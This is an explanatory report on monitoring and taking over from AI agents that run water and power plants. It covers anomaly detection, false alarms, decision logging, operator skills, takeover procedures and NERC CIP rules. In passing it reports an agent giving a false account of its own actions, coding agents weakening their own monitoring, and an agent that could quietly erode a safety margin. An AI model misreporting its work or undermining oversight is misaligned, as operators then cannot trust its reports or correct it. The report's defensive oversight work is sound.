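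Five rules that check plant readings for contradictions caught 12 of the 35 attacks in SWaT, a water treatment benchmark, and nine rules caught 20. In one of these attacks, the main pump was off but a standby pump kept the water flowing, so the flow contradicted the main pump's status. In another, a tank's level reading fell by a millimetre a second while the meters showed the tank filling. The rules rejected none of 25 sets of normal data from SWaT and two other water benchmarks. Nijsse and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which similar rules flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. The rules miss attacks that affect a part of the plant with no meter or that stay within normal noise.

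Nijsse and colleagues built the rules to vet data that several plants use to train a shared detector, so these figures do not measure how quickly a live alarm would sound. The recordings also contain attacks rather than agents' mistakes. That matters little for false readings, which look much the same whoever caused them, but the tests provide no evidence about detecting an agent that makes poor decisions from good data.

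The rules also rarely catch genuine readings in the wrong order. Such readings broke the rules in fewer than 0.4% of rows, because each stretch was still physically consistent. A replica historian that served yesterday's data would pass for the same reason, so the utility still needs timestamps and a running counter. SWaT's chemical analysers had drifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings, so Nijsse and colleagues left them out of the detector's training. Checks on an agent that adjusts a chlorine dose would therefore probably be weaker than checks on one that runs a pump.

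The method also suits water better than thermal power. On HAI, a test bed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the software found no rules linking equipment to flow and only three weak balances, which accepted every batch of data. Grid operators use a different tool, a state estimator, which fits one consistent picture of the network to all its measurements. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* explains that the estimator fails to find a solution if the equipment data are wrong.

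Using a language model as the detector looks less promising so far. Lenz and colleagues tried one on SWaT, but monitoring the whole plant needed more memory than their 96 GB computing node had. When the model monitored individual stages, it raised alerts almost constantly, except in one stage where readings varied little.

### When normal changes

A detector that learns what is normal can go out of date, just as an agent can. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on recordings from SWaT, HAI and a water-distribution test bed called WADI. Each detector scored how far readings were from the normal behavior it had learned, and only 1% of the normal training data scored above the threshold. On later normal readings from SWaT, four detectors gave scores above the threshold 78% to 80% of the time. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit models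 of the process, did so 1.3% of the time. That is encouraging for explicit models, though GeCo separated attacks from normal operation rather poorly on WADI.

The natural remedy is to keep updating the detector's reference for normal behaviour. Shi and colleagues found that this greatly improved three detectors on WADI but worsened results in all eight cases where the original reference still fitted. One attack on SWaT lasted ten hours, long enough for the updates to include part of it as normal behaviour. Updating only where readings stayed far from the reference raised the average score to 0.809, from 0.751 with no updates and 0.759 with constant updates, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, they used the whole recording to decide where to update, and a control room would not have that recording in real time.

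If an agent runs the tank slightly lower each week, the effect is a slower version of the ten-hour attack. A monitor that relearns its baseline every month would treat each new level as normal. The utility should keep at least one fixed reference, such as the pump's flow at its last overhaul or the tank's levels in the year before the agent arrived.

**Forecast errors.** CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest statistical process control, which tracks a measurement and flags values outside its usual spread. Suppose the agent starts the pump at 22:00 each night and forecasts the level at 03:00, with errors that usually have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A single night's error has to reach 0.6 m to stand out, which corresponds to the pump losing 36 m³ an hour. Averaging the errors over 30 nights divides the noise by √30, so a loss of about 7 m³ an hour can be detected, but this takes a month. The leak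 detector in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) had a similar trade-off. It found abrupt leaks in less than half a day, but took between 3 and 21 days to find some slow ones and missed five of the nine slow leaks in its 2019 data.

To compare the agent with a simple controller, a program can use the mass balance and the metered demand to calculate what the tank level would be if the PLC's clock had been running the pump. With the clock, the level would stay about 1.25 m above the fire reserve for most of the day. If the agent's average is 0.75 m above the reserve, its savings come from reducing the town's safety margin by half a metre, which a reviewer could not see from any single command.

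Each night, the utility can test the agent on the same few dozen recorded situations. Because the inputs are fixed, a change in the answers probably comes from a change in the model or its instructions rather than in the plant. A model's answers can also vary when nothing has changed, so the comparison should use many runs of each case.

**Operator overrides.** In the example with twenty tanks, 24 requests a day went to an operator. If operators usually reject two a day, or 14 a week, chance gives a standard deviation of about √14 = 3.7. A week with more than 25 rejections, about three standard deviations above the usual number, deserves an investigation. A week with only one or two does too, because the agent may have improved or the operators may have stopped reading the requests. Harmful test requests, which the gate blocks even if an operator approves them, would help to show which has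 happened.

### The false alarm problem

If the noise follows a normal distribution, a three-sigma threshold gives a false alarm in 0.27% of checks. Widening the threshold slightly, to 0.093 m, lowers this to 0.1%, and the check still detects the frozen sensor at 20:10. But checking every five minutes means 105,120 checks a year, so even the lower rate produces about 105 false alarms a year.

Suppose the tank has four real failures a year and the check catches 90% of them. The share of alarms that are real is then

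3.6 / (3.6 + 105) = 3.3%.

An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 97% of the time, and twenty tanks would produce nearly six false alarms a day. Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy, from a paper by Axelsson. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits that paper. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

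This problem doesn't show up in published test results because test beds pack many attacks into a few days. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), 12% of SWaT's test data and 4% of HAI's are anomalous. If 12% of the data were anomalous, 99% of the same check's alarms would be correct. When a vendor advertises 99% precision, a utility should ask how common failures were in the test.

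One remedy is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only if two checks in a row fail. Another is to require two different signals, such as the mass balance and the pressure gauge, to agree. The table is based on the assumptions that a real failure lasts long enough for both checks to fail and that the pressure gauge detects failures as well as the mass balance does.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Failures caught, of 4 | Alarms that are real | Added delay |
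|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failed check | 105 | 3.6 | 3% | None |
| Two in a row, if false alarms are independent | 0.1 | 3.6 | 97% | 5 minutes |
| Two in a row, if a tenth of false alarms repeat | 10.5 | 3.6 | 26% | 5 minutes |
| Two signals agree, if their errors are independent | 0.1 | 3.2 | 97% | Until the slower signal responds |

The third row is more realistic than the second because a badly calibrated flow meter will be wrong at the next check too, whereas random noise rarely repeats. Separate signals can also be wrong for the same reason, for example if both reach the control centre over the same radio link. Requiring both signals to agree means missing any failure that either one misses, so the share caught falls from 90% to 81%.

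The delay would do little harm at the tank. Requiring two failed checks in a row would expose the frozen sensor at 20:15 instead of 20:10, and the water would fall another 8 cm. In the simulated chemical plant, where the fastest fault caused a shutdown in 6.9 minutes, the same rule would trigger the alarm after the plant had stopped.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If a single failed check only suspends the agent for an hour and returns the pump to its normal 3 m and 5 m levels, the utility loses little. Even perfect planning between 3.0 m and 5.5 m saves only $6,100 a year, or 70 cents an hour, so 105 needless suspensions would cost about $73. The utility can therefore set the suspension to trigger easily and call an operator only when the alarm persists. An operator still has to check persistent alarms, because a PLC with a frozen level sensor will run the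 pump badly even without the agent.

Grouping related alarms also reduces the number that analysts have to check. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) describes a detector for computer logs that raised 39,830 false alarms, a false positive rate of 18.5%. The paper proposes grouping linked alarms so that an analyst checks one from each group.

### The alarm system that failed in 2003

Monitoring software can fail without anyone noticing. The official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that this happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, in the hours before the blackout of 14 August 2003. The blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

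| Time | FirstEnergy's computers | The grid |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls while processing an alarm | Voltages have begun to deteriorate |
| 14:27 | No alarm sounds | A 345 kV line trips and reconnects |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too | |
| 15:05 | No alarm sounds | A second 345 kV line hits a tree and trips |
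| 15:08 | Staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | No alarm sounds | A third line hits a tree and trips |
| 15:41 | No alarm sounds | The line that tripped at 14:27 trips for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff about the alarm problem | |

For most of this time the rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements. Operators could have found the trouble by checking their screens one by one, but they had no reason to, because they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy and the system had no alarm to warn them that its alarms had failed. While the servers were down, the pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid value, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

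AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about the first line. FirstEnergy's operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. The IT staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the control room. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every expected process running, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes of the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Overgrown trees caused the line failures, and better communication could have made up for the missing alarms.

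A utility that monitors an agent can fix the technical weakness cheaply. Once an hour, a program can send the monitor data from a simulated tank whose level reading is stuck. If the alarm does not reach the operator's screen within 20 minutes, a separate timer sounds its own buzzer. This tests the whole path from the data to the screen, which FirstEnergy's diagnostics did not. The timer should not run on the monitor's server, and a backup copy of the monitor should start fresh instead of loading the state that stalled the original.

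The agent needs a similar test. A count of its tool calls would show within minutes if it was answering without fresh data, as happened at the Korean air-conditioning plant.

### One record for each decision

An alarm alerts the utility to a problem but seldom identifies it. Lee writes that too many industrial organisations cannot work out after an incident what happened, when or why, and that autonomous decision-making will make this harder. The evidence for a single decision by an agent is split among the historian, which has the level reading; the vendor, which has the model; the tool server, which has the tool call; and the PLC, which has the result.

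CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For the tank, every request could have its own number that each program copies into its log, so that an investigator can find all the log entries for that request.

| Part of the record | Example | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tank agent, acting on a request from operator 12 | Someone else using the agent's login |
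| Inputs as the agent received them | Level 4.5 m, time 20:00, quality good | Old, frozen or misread data |
| Model, instructions and settings, with versions | Vendor's model of 3 November, instructions version 7 | A change in the agent |
| Tool call | Start level 2.5 m until 22:00 | A wrong unit or value |
| Gate's decision | Accepted | A limit in the wrong place |
| Value the gate read back from the PLC | 2.5 m | A compromised tool server, or an invented action |
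| What the plant did next | Pump off; outlet pressure falling | A bad decision or a faulty sensor |

The utility should take the most care in recording the agent's inputs. The record should hold the tag values the agent received and any documents or notes it read. If the utility stores only a tag's name and looks up its value later, the historian may return an estimate that the agent never received.

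The utility should keep records of all the agent's decisions, including those that looked normal. CIP-015-1 requires companies to retain network data only when they relate to anomalous activity, so the traffic from a mistake that nobody noticed for a month may be gone. Storing the decision records costs little, since 480 decisions a day at 50 kB each come to less than 9 GB a year. The agent should be unable to alter or delete these records, because some coding agents have weakened their own monitoring.

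### The agent's own explanation

An investigator can also ask the agent why it acted, but the answer is weak evidence, even though it will usually be clear and plausible. A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before, and that text need not match the process that led to the action. For example, the Korean agent blamed the plant for setpoint changes it had never made.

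CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to request documentation of how an AI system reached its output, but they call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for OT. Those techniques mostly help developers examine a model, and they are different from a model's written description of itself.

An agent's explanation is useful as a list of claims to check. If the agent writes that it held the pump off because the level was 4.5 m and power was expensive until 22:00, the utility can confirm from the record that the agent received both facts. To test whether either one affected the decision, the utility can rerun it with one input changed. Suppose the agent holds the pump off in 19 of 20 reruns at 4.5 m, and in 18 of 20 when the level is 2.8 m. The level then made almost no difference, even though the agent gave it as a reason. The test needs the complete inputs and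 the same version of the model, which the vendor may already have withdrawn.

Safeguards should not depend on the agent's explanation. *TwinGridShield* (2026) describes a predictive gate for grid agents, similar to the one tested on the distillation column, that does not use the text that led to a command. A persuasive reason therefore cannot get a dangerous command through, but the gate's guarantee does not cover incorrect measurements or an outdated map of the network.

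## The skills to notice a failure and take over

An alarm protects the tank only if someone on duty understands it and can run the pump without the agent. Operators, control engineers, security analysts and AI specialists each have part of the knowledge needed.

### Who would notice what

The table is a judgement based on what each group works with every day, not a test result.

| Group | Failures they would probably recognise | Failures they would probably miss |
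|---|---|---|
| Operators | A level that doesn't fit the pump and the demand; a pump that never started; a plan that ignores tonight's hydrant test | A stolen login; a new model version; a decline so slow that each shift takes it for normal |
| Control engineers | A "3" where the PLC expects a percentage; two controllers working against each other; a gate limit in the wrong place | False instructions in a fault report; anything that happens overnight and leaves no alarm |
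| Security analysts | A new connection to a PLC; an engineer's password used from the agent's server; an altered tool server | A valid command that is wrong for tonight; a frozen sensor |
| AI specialists | Invented actions; answers given without fresh data; changed behaviour after an update | A wrong unit; a sensor that staff have learned to ignore; a start level too close to the fire reserve |

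A change could go unchallenged even if the operator, engineer, analyst and AI specialist all do their jobs well. Suppose a vendor updates the model and the new version lets the tank fall to 2.5 m each evening instead of 3 m. The operator sees the lower level but assumes that an engineer approved it. The engineer would object but doesn't look at evening trends. The analyst sees activity from an approved account. The AI specialist knows about the update but not that 2.5 m leaves only half an hour of water above the fire reserve.

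Security staff can also close an incident too early. According to an article from the SANS Institute, an incident may look contained on the computers while setpoints in the plant are still wrong. A small utility may have neither the analysts nor the AI specialists it needs.

Bochman raised the problem at the April 2026 summit with its host, Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer (not the Robert M. Lee who heads Dragos). Lee agreed that cybersecurity professionals have neither the remit nor the skills to detect an agent's built-in failures. "If I heard him right," Bochman writes, Lee thought the work might fall to another job function, perhaps one that doesn't exist yet. This is a hedged recollection of one conversation, which Bochman planned to follow up. The gap looks real, but there are ways to fill it besides creating a new job.

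### A new job, a team, training or a shared service

Employers are already creating AI security and governance jobs. SANS Institute's *SANS Research* (2026) summarises a survey of 947 cybersecurity leaders and recruiters. Among organisations that were adding roles, 34% had added AI security specialists, 32% AI security engineers and 30% AI governance analysts. The survey covers cybersecurity in general, so people in these roles may not know how a water tank behaves. A utility's version of the job would include setting the gate's limits, reading the refused requests and rerunning old decisions after each update. Someone with experience of both plant and AI may be hard to find, since 55% of senior cybersecurity hires already take six months or longer. One person working 40 hours a week would also be absent for the other 128 hours.

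A utility can form a joint review team from existing roles. If an operator, an engineer, an analyst and someone from the vendor spent an hour a week reviewing the agent's decision records, they would probably catch the Monday update within days. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a similar mix for governing AI: senior leaders, OT, IT and AI experts, cybersecurity teams and vendors. They also recommend including operators in regular reviews. A team's weakness is that no one may take responsibility for a shared problem, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy's IT staff did not tell the control room about the failed servers. One member therefore needs the authority to suspend the agent between meetings.

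Training can reach the staff on duty at 03:00. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise teaching OT staff the basics of AI and what to do when its output is invalid. In the SANS workforce survey, 54% of organisations had AI governance policies, but only 38% gave staff comprehensive AI security training. Asked to choose, 60% called a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff, though SANS sells training and so has an interest in that result. Short training could teach an operator to compare the level with the pump and the flow, check the agent's reports against the command log, and use the stop switch, but not to find out why a model had changed.

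Sharing specialists may be the only way small utilities can afford any. The US has about 50,000 small and medium water utilities and 500 large ones, according to the count Bochman cites. If 1% of the smaller ones, or 500, connected an agent and each needed three hours of expert review a week, 50 reviewers working 30 hours each could cover the 1,500 hours. Giving each of those utilities its own reviewer would take 500 people. Shared reviewers couldn't drive to a pumping station, though. A shared service that held logins for hundreds of plants would also be a tempting target, so it should receive only copies of the decision records.

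A large utility would probably do best with a joint team and one named owner, and a small utility with a shared service that reviews its read-only agent. Both need operators who can stop the agent without asking anyone. Utilities can hold off on creating a separate profession until a few of them have run agents long enough to know what the job involves.

### How people come to rely on automation

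Even well-trained operators may miss failures after months with a reliable agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then gets little practice, yet has to act in unusual conditions that require more skill than normal operation. People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge based her argument on earlier research, but later experiments support much of it.

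Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well people watch an automated aid in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a flight-simulation task. All the students had instruments showing the same information, and some also had an aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments.

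Experts also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% in the least experienced group and 46% in the most experienced.

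Adding a person to an AI system doesn't reliably improve its results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An operator who approves an agent's requests may therefore be a weaker safeguard than the operator's record without AI suggests.

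Losing a skill is a separate problem from trusting a machine too much, and it shows only when people work without the machine. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

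Some skills last longer than others without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what came next and recognising failed instruments. If the same holds for water utilities, an operator who has spent two years watching an agent will remember how to start a pump but may not notice that a level reading has frozen.

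None of these experiments involved a utility, and a control room has alarms and colleagues that a laboratory lacks. CISA and ASD's ACSC still expect both effects, missed information and lost manual skills, in OT. Bainbridge's remedy was to give operators direct control for a short time in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. At the tank, operators could plan the pumping themselves one day a week. A perfect agent would save $1,200 a year over a clock, so this would cost about $170 a year in lost savings.

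Staff shortages make the problem worse. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security found that 68% of organisations would face delays or severe risk in responding to an incident if they lost one or two key people, and that 33% were using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). A utility that replaces a retiring operator with an agent may lose the person best able to take over from it.

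### Taking over from the agent

The PLC stores the setpoints and holds an agent sends and keeps applying them after the agent is switched off. Suppose that at 20:00, with the tank at 4.5 m, an agent puts a hold on the pump and plans to release it at 22:00. An operator who distrusts the plan shuts the agent down at 20:30. If the hold has no expiry time, nothing releases it, so the tank reaches the fire reserve at 22:30 and is empty at 00:30. If the operator had left the agent running, the pump would have started at 22:00 with 2.5 m in the tank.

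The operator therefore needs a procedure that covers the plant as well as the agent:

1. **Stop new actions.** A switch in the control room makes the gate refuse every request from the agent. This works even if the agent has stopped responding. If the water is already near the fire reserve, the operator starts the pump next and does the remaining steps while it runs.
2. **Cancel queued actions.** Staff copy the request queue and then empty it. They also look for timed commands in SCADA, open work orders and tasks that the agent has passed to other agents.
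3. **Revoke credentials.** This includes the agent's certificate, the tool server's login and any open sessions. Someone then tries the old credentials to confirm that they fail.
4. **Check every setpoint the agent changed.** The gate's log provides a list. Staff also compare all the PLC's settings with the last approved copy, in case a change went through another route.
5. **Return to conventional or manual control.** The operator removes any holds and restores the normal levels of 3 m and 5 m, after confirming the tank's level with the pressure gauge or by looking inside. If the level sensor has failed, a crew runs the pump by hand.
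6. **Preserve the logs.** Staff copy the decision records, the agent's instructions and notes, and the PLC's settings from before and after the takeover. They ask the vendor to keep the model version available.

The order matters because an agent that hasn't been blocked may change the setpoints again a few minutes after an operator restores them. Someone who has stolen the agent's login could do the same if staff check the setpoints before revoking the login. Staff copy the logs last because the plant is more urgent, but any step that destroys evidence, such as emptying the queue or restarting a server, has to wait the few seconds a copy takes.

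For the fourth step, the utility needs a record of the plant's correct settings. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise maintaining a "known good state" and adding ways to bypass or replace an AI system to existing safety and incident procedures. Twenty stations with two levels each have 40 setpoints. Checking them by hand at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which is longer than the tank takes to fall from 3 m to its fire reserve. A program can compare them with the approved copy in seconds. The operator should stagger the corrections so that twenty pumps don't start together.

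Some effects remain after staff correct the settings. If the tank is at 2.5 m, the pump takes five hours to refill it to 5 m at normal demand. Staff also have to reopen any alarms the agent acknowledged and remove any false forecasts it stored in the historian.

### How long staff could run the plant by hand

*SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (Christopher, 2026) reports that only 15% of respondents considered themselves fully able to keep critical operations going by hand for over two days. According to *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), 34% thought they could partly manage it, and 40% didn't know whether they could. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners across many industries, so these figures aren't rates for utilities. Seven security vendors, including Dragos, sponsored the survey.

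The 40% may be more worrying, because nobody knows whether a plant can be run by hand if nobody has tried. Security leaders were far more confident in a separate, smaller survey. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that every leader who answered expected production to continue even if the office IT were fully compromised, and 62% of them expected to run temporarily on manual controls. The two surveys asked different questions, and SANS did not publish the number of leaders, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

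Water utilities looked better in an earlier survey, in which 61% of facilities had tested and confirmed that they could run manually without their usual SCADA screens, while 39% could not or were unsure (Parsons, 2025, *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*). The reported result does not specify a minimum duration, and a plant that can run by hand for an afternoon may not manage two days. In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual running. The surveys used different wording and samples, so the fall from 56% or 61% to 15% is not a trend.

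SANS's question is also about manual operation without central SCADA or its equivalent, which is worse than losing an agent because a utility that stops an agent normally keeps its SCADA system and PLCs. Even if the SCADA server failed, the tank's PLC would keep starting the pump at 3 m and stopping it at 5 m. Staff have to switch pumps by hand only when they can't trust the PLC or its sensor, for example after an agent has edited the control logic.

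In that case, the pump needs 16 switching operations in 48 hours, because it starts and stops once in each six-hour cycle. Twenty similar stations need 320. At half an hour each, including the drive, that is 160 hours of work, so at least four people have to be on duty around the clock. With eight-hour shifts, the utility needs about twelve people who know the stations. A small utility could reduce the work by partly closing a valve at each pump so that its flow roughly matches demand, if its staff know how to do that safely.

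### A takeover drill

Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an incident, can show who would phone whom but not whether an old password still works. Zorz reports that leaders required enterprise IT security staff to take part in 83% of their exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. In the previous year's survey, described in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), organisations that included frontline technicians were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. Respondents rated their own readiness, and well-run organisations may simply be more likely to invite technicians. Still, the people who would run the pump by hand need the practice most.

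A drill for the town tank could use a spare PLC, a simulated tank and a copy of the operator's screen, so the town's water is never at risk. It starts with the tank at 4.5 m, the pump off and demand at 300 m³ an hour. Testers freeze the level reading and have the agent report that all is well. They also plant three changes for staff to find: a hold on the pump with no expiry time, a start level of 2.5 m at a second station, and a request queued for 22:00. Staff know that a drill will happen that month, but not when it will happen or what will fail. The most experienced operator sits out, to test the dependence that 68% of organisations reported.

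| What to measure | Possible target |
|---|---|
| Time from the frozen reading to someone recognising it | 20 minutes |
| Time from recognition until the gate refuses the agent's requests | 5 minutes |
| Queued actions that still ran | None |
| Old credentials that still worked | None |
| Planted changes that staff found | All three |
| Lowest true water level | Above 2.5 m |
| Whether someone who was absent can reconstruct events from the logs | Every change, with its time and source |

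The drill should include a trip to the pumping station, because travel may take longer than all the other steps. Suppose the alarm sounds after 10 minutes, the operator spends 20 minutes deciding, and the pump won't start remotely, so a crew drives two hours to the station. The crew arrives after two and a half hours, exactly when the tank reaches its fire reserve. If demand is 450 m³ an hour instead of 300, the level on arrival is 0.75 m. A utility that gets this result needs a float switch, a fuller tank or a closer crew, and training the operator further won't help much.

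Some drills should contain no fault. If the agent is faulty in every drill, staff will learn to stop it every time, and the drills will not measure whether they can tell a good plan from a bad one. Testers can have the agent make an unusual but correct request, such as filling a tank early before a hydrant test, and record whether staff reject it.

The SANS Institute's article recommends quarterly exercises. Ten drills would take two and a half years, and even if staff succeeded in all ten, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would still be 26%. The utility will learn more by changing the fault, the shift and which staff member is absent each time than by repeating a drill that everyone has learned to pass.

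## Regulation, audits and change control

The law requires only some of the limits, testing and monitoring that a utility can apply to its agent, and the requirements depend on where the utility is and whether it supplies electricity or water. The strictest rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP), which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes for companies that run the bulk electric system, roughly the high-voltage grid and the larger power stations. In the United States, the standards become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

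Almost all of these standards were written before generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, as Tom Alrich, a longtime commentator on them, points out in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* on Energy Central. A company that wants to connect an agent has to work out how rules for employees, devices and software apply to something that doesn't fully fit any of those categories.

### Which systems the standards cover

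Companies start with CIP-002 because it determines how many of the other standards they must follow. They list the computer systems whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and rate each one as high, medium or low impact. The requirements for low-impact systems are much lighter.

An agent that writes setpoints to a large power station would probably meet the 15-minute test. Alrich reads the test as excluding an agent that only advises an operator, so an authorised operator can follow its advice without any CIP requirement applying to the agent. It is less clear how the test applies to slow mistakes. If an agent that schedules a battery empties it at noon, the grid may not be affected until the evening peak six hours later.

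Ratings can also miss central control of many sites. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes affiliates and contractors that controlled several operators' generation from a single point. Together the generators met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems as low impact. FERC did not blame AI, but an agent sold as a service could easily create the same gap. If one vendor's agent adjusted the output of eight 200 MW wind farms with eight different owners, each owner would see a low-impact site, but the agent would control 1,600 MW, which is above the 1,500 MW threshold at which a control centre for generation becomes medium impact.

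CIP-003-11, which FERC (2026) approved in March, tightens the rules for low-impact systems by adding controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These controls would help against someone who steals an agent's login, but would do little to stop the agent itself from sending a wrong setpoint, because the agent is an authenticated user and the command isn't malicious.

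### Access rules written for people

CIP-004 covers people with access to the more important systems. They need training and a background check, and the company must authorise their access and remove it when they leave. The company can't usefully apply criminal record checks or training courses to an AI agent. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2023), written for a later version of the standard, describes training as "appropriate to individual roles, functions, or responsibilities".

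Alrich says he has heard well-known people in grid security discuss how to expand the standards to allow AI. He strongly objects to any change that would treat agents as vetted employees with full access. He argues that nobody can audit a language model or be sure that a vendor's fix will hold, whereas the grid needs complete certainty. That bar is too high, since no operator or relay meets it. But his conclusion seems right for a simpler reason. An employer can learn something about a person from a background check, but nothing about a model. The nearest equivalent for a model would be test results.

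A more immediate problem arises when an agent with an approved account answers questions in a staff chat channel. Anyone in the channel can then obtain data that they are not authorized to open directly under CIP-004. An auditor who compares accounts with approvals would find nothing wrong, because the agent has an approval and the staff have no accounts. The tool server should therefore check the permissions of both the agent and the person asking.

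CIP-005 has a similar weakness in its rules for remote access. It requires a perimeter around covered systems and a stated reason for each connection through it. People who connect remotely must go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication. NERC's definition of this kind of access covers sessions that a person starts and excludes routine traffic between systems. It therefore seems to cover an agent that changes a setpoint at an engineer's request, but not the same agent acting on its own schedule. A cautious company would send both requests through the intermediate computer. The standard fits a vendor-hosted agent better, because it requires companies to be able to identify and cut off vendors' remote sessions, including automated ones.

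### Protected information and suppliers

CIP-011 requires companies to protect information that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to the grid's control systems. *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information*, by the regional auditor Texas RE, does not count isolated details, such as a single IP address or device name, as protected information. An agent could combine hundreds of these details into a network map, so a company has to classify the agent's output as well as the files it reads.

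Since January 2024, CIP-004-7 has made it easier to keep protected information in the cloud, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. Under the test that NERC (2021) put out for comment while drafting the change, people have access only if they can both obtain and use the information. A storage company that holds encrypted files but no key therefore doesn't have access, because it can't use them. Most language-model services have to process text in readable form, so encrypting it in transit isn't enough to rule out access. The utility needs to know who at the vendor can read the agent's inputs and how long the vendor keeps them.

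CIP-013 covers purchasing and requires a company's plan to address matters such as how vendors report security incidents, disclose known vulnerabilities and let customers verify software. The required topics do not include notice of a new model version. The standard also does not require companies to reopen existing contracts, so an agent feature added to a two-year-old product may never get a supplier review.

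### The monitoring timetable

CIP-015, the standard for monitoring traffic inside control networks, is not yet enforceable. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* explains that the compliance dates follow from the first version's schedule, although some companies thought the compliance period began when FERC approved the second version on 10 August 2026.

| Date | What companies must monitor |
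|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | High-impact systems, and medium-impact systems at control centres that outside networks can reach |
| 1 October 2029 | The systems that control and log access at those control centres |
| 1 October 2030 | The remaining medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach, such as those at substations |
| 1 October 2031 | The access systems for those sites |

A company that connects an agent now could run it for nearly two years before the first deadline. The 2029 phase may matter more for agents because it probably covers the server that checks an agent's identity.

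### What FERC's auditors found

On 13 October 2026, FERC staff published *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, based on non-public audits of several US companies over the previous year. One of its three lessons concerns access through "super intelligence" tools. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's name for all AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term but left the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The FERC report's examples of these tools are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*.

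Auditors found that these tools were increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. According to Ampyx Cyber, companies generally had the tools under control but handled their access in different ways. Most of the companies' security practices met the mandatory requirements.

The AI lesson refers to three binding requirements of CIP-004-7. R4 requires companies to authorise access, R5 to revoke it, and R6 to do both for protected information and verify who has access to it. The report also offers advice on remote access, system security, information protection and suppliers. Any advice that goes beyond the standards is voluntary, because the staff can't create new duties in such a report. The previous edition, FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), carries a notice that it does not bind the Commission.

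The findings show that AI has reached these networks, which was hard to establish from vendors' announcements. However, the description could apply equally to a Copilot licence on an engineer's laptop or an agent with a SCADA login, so the findings are not evidence that agents are operating the grid.

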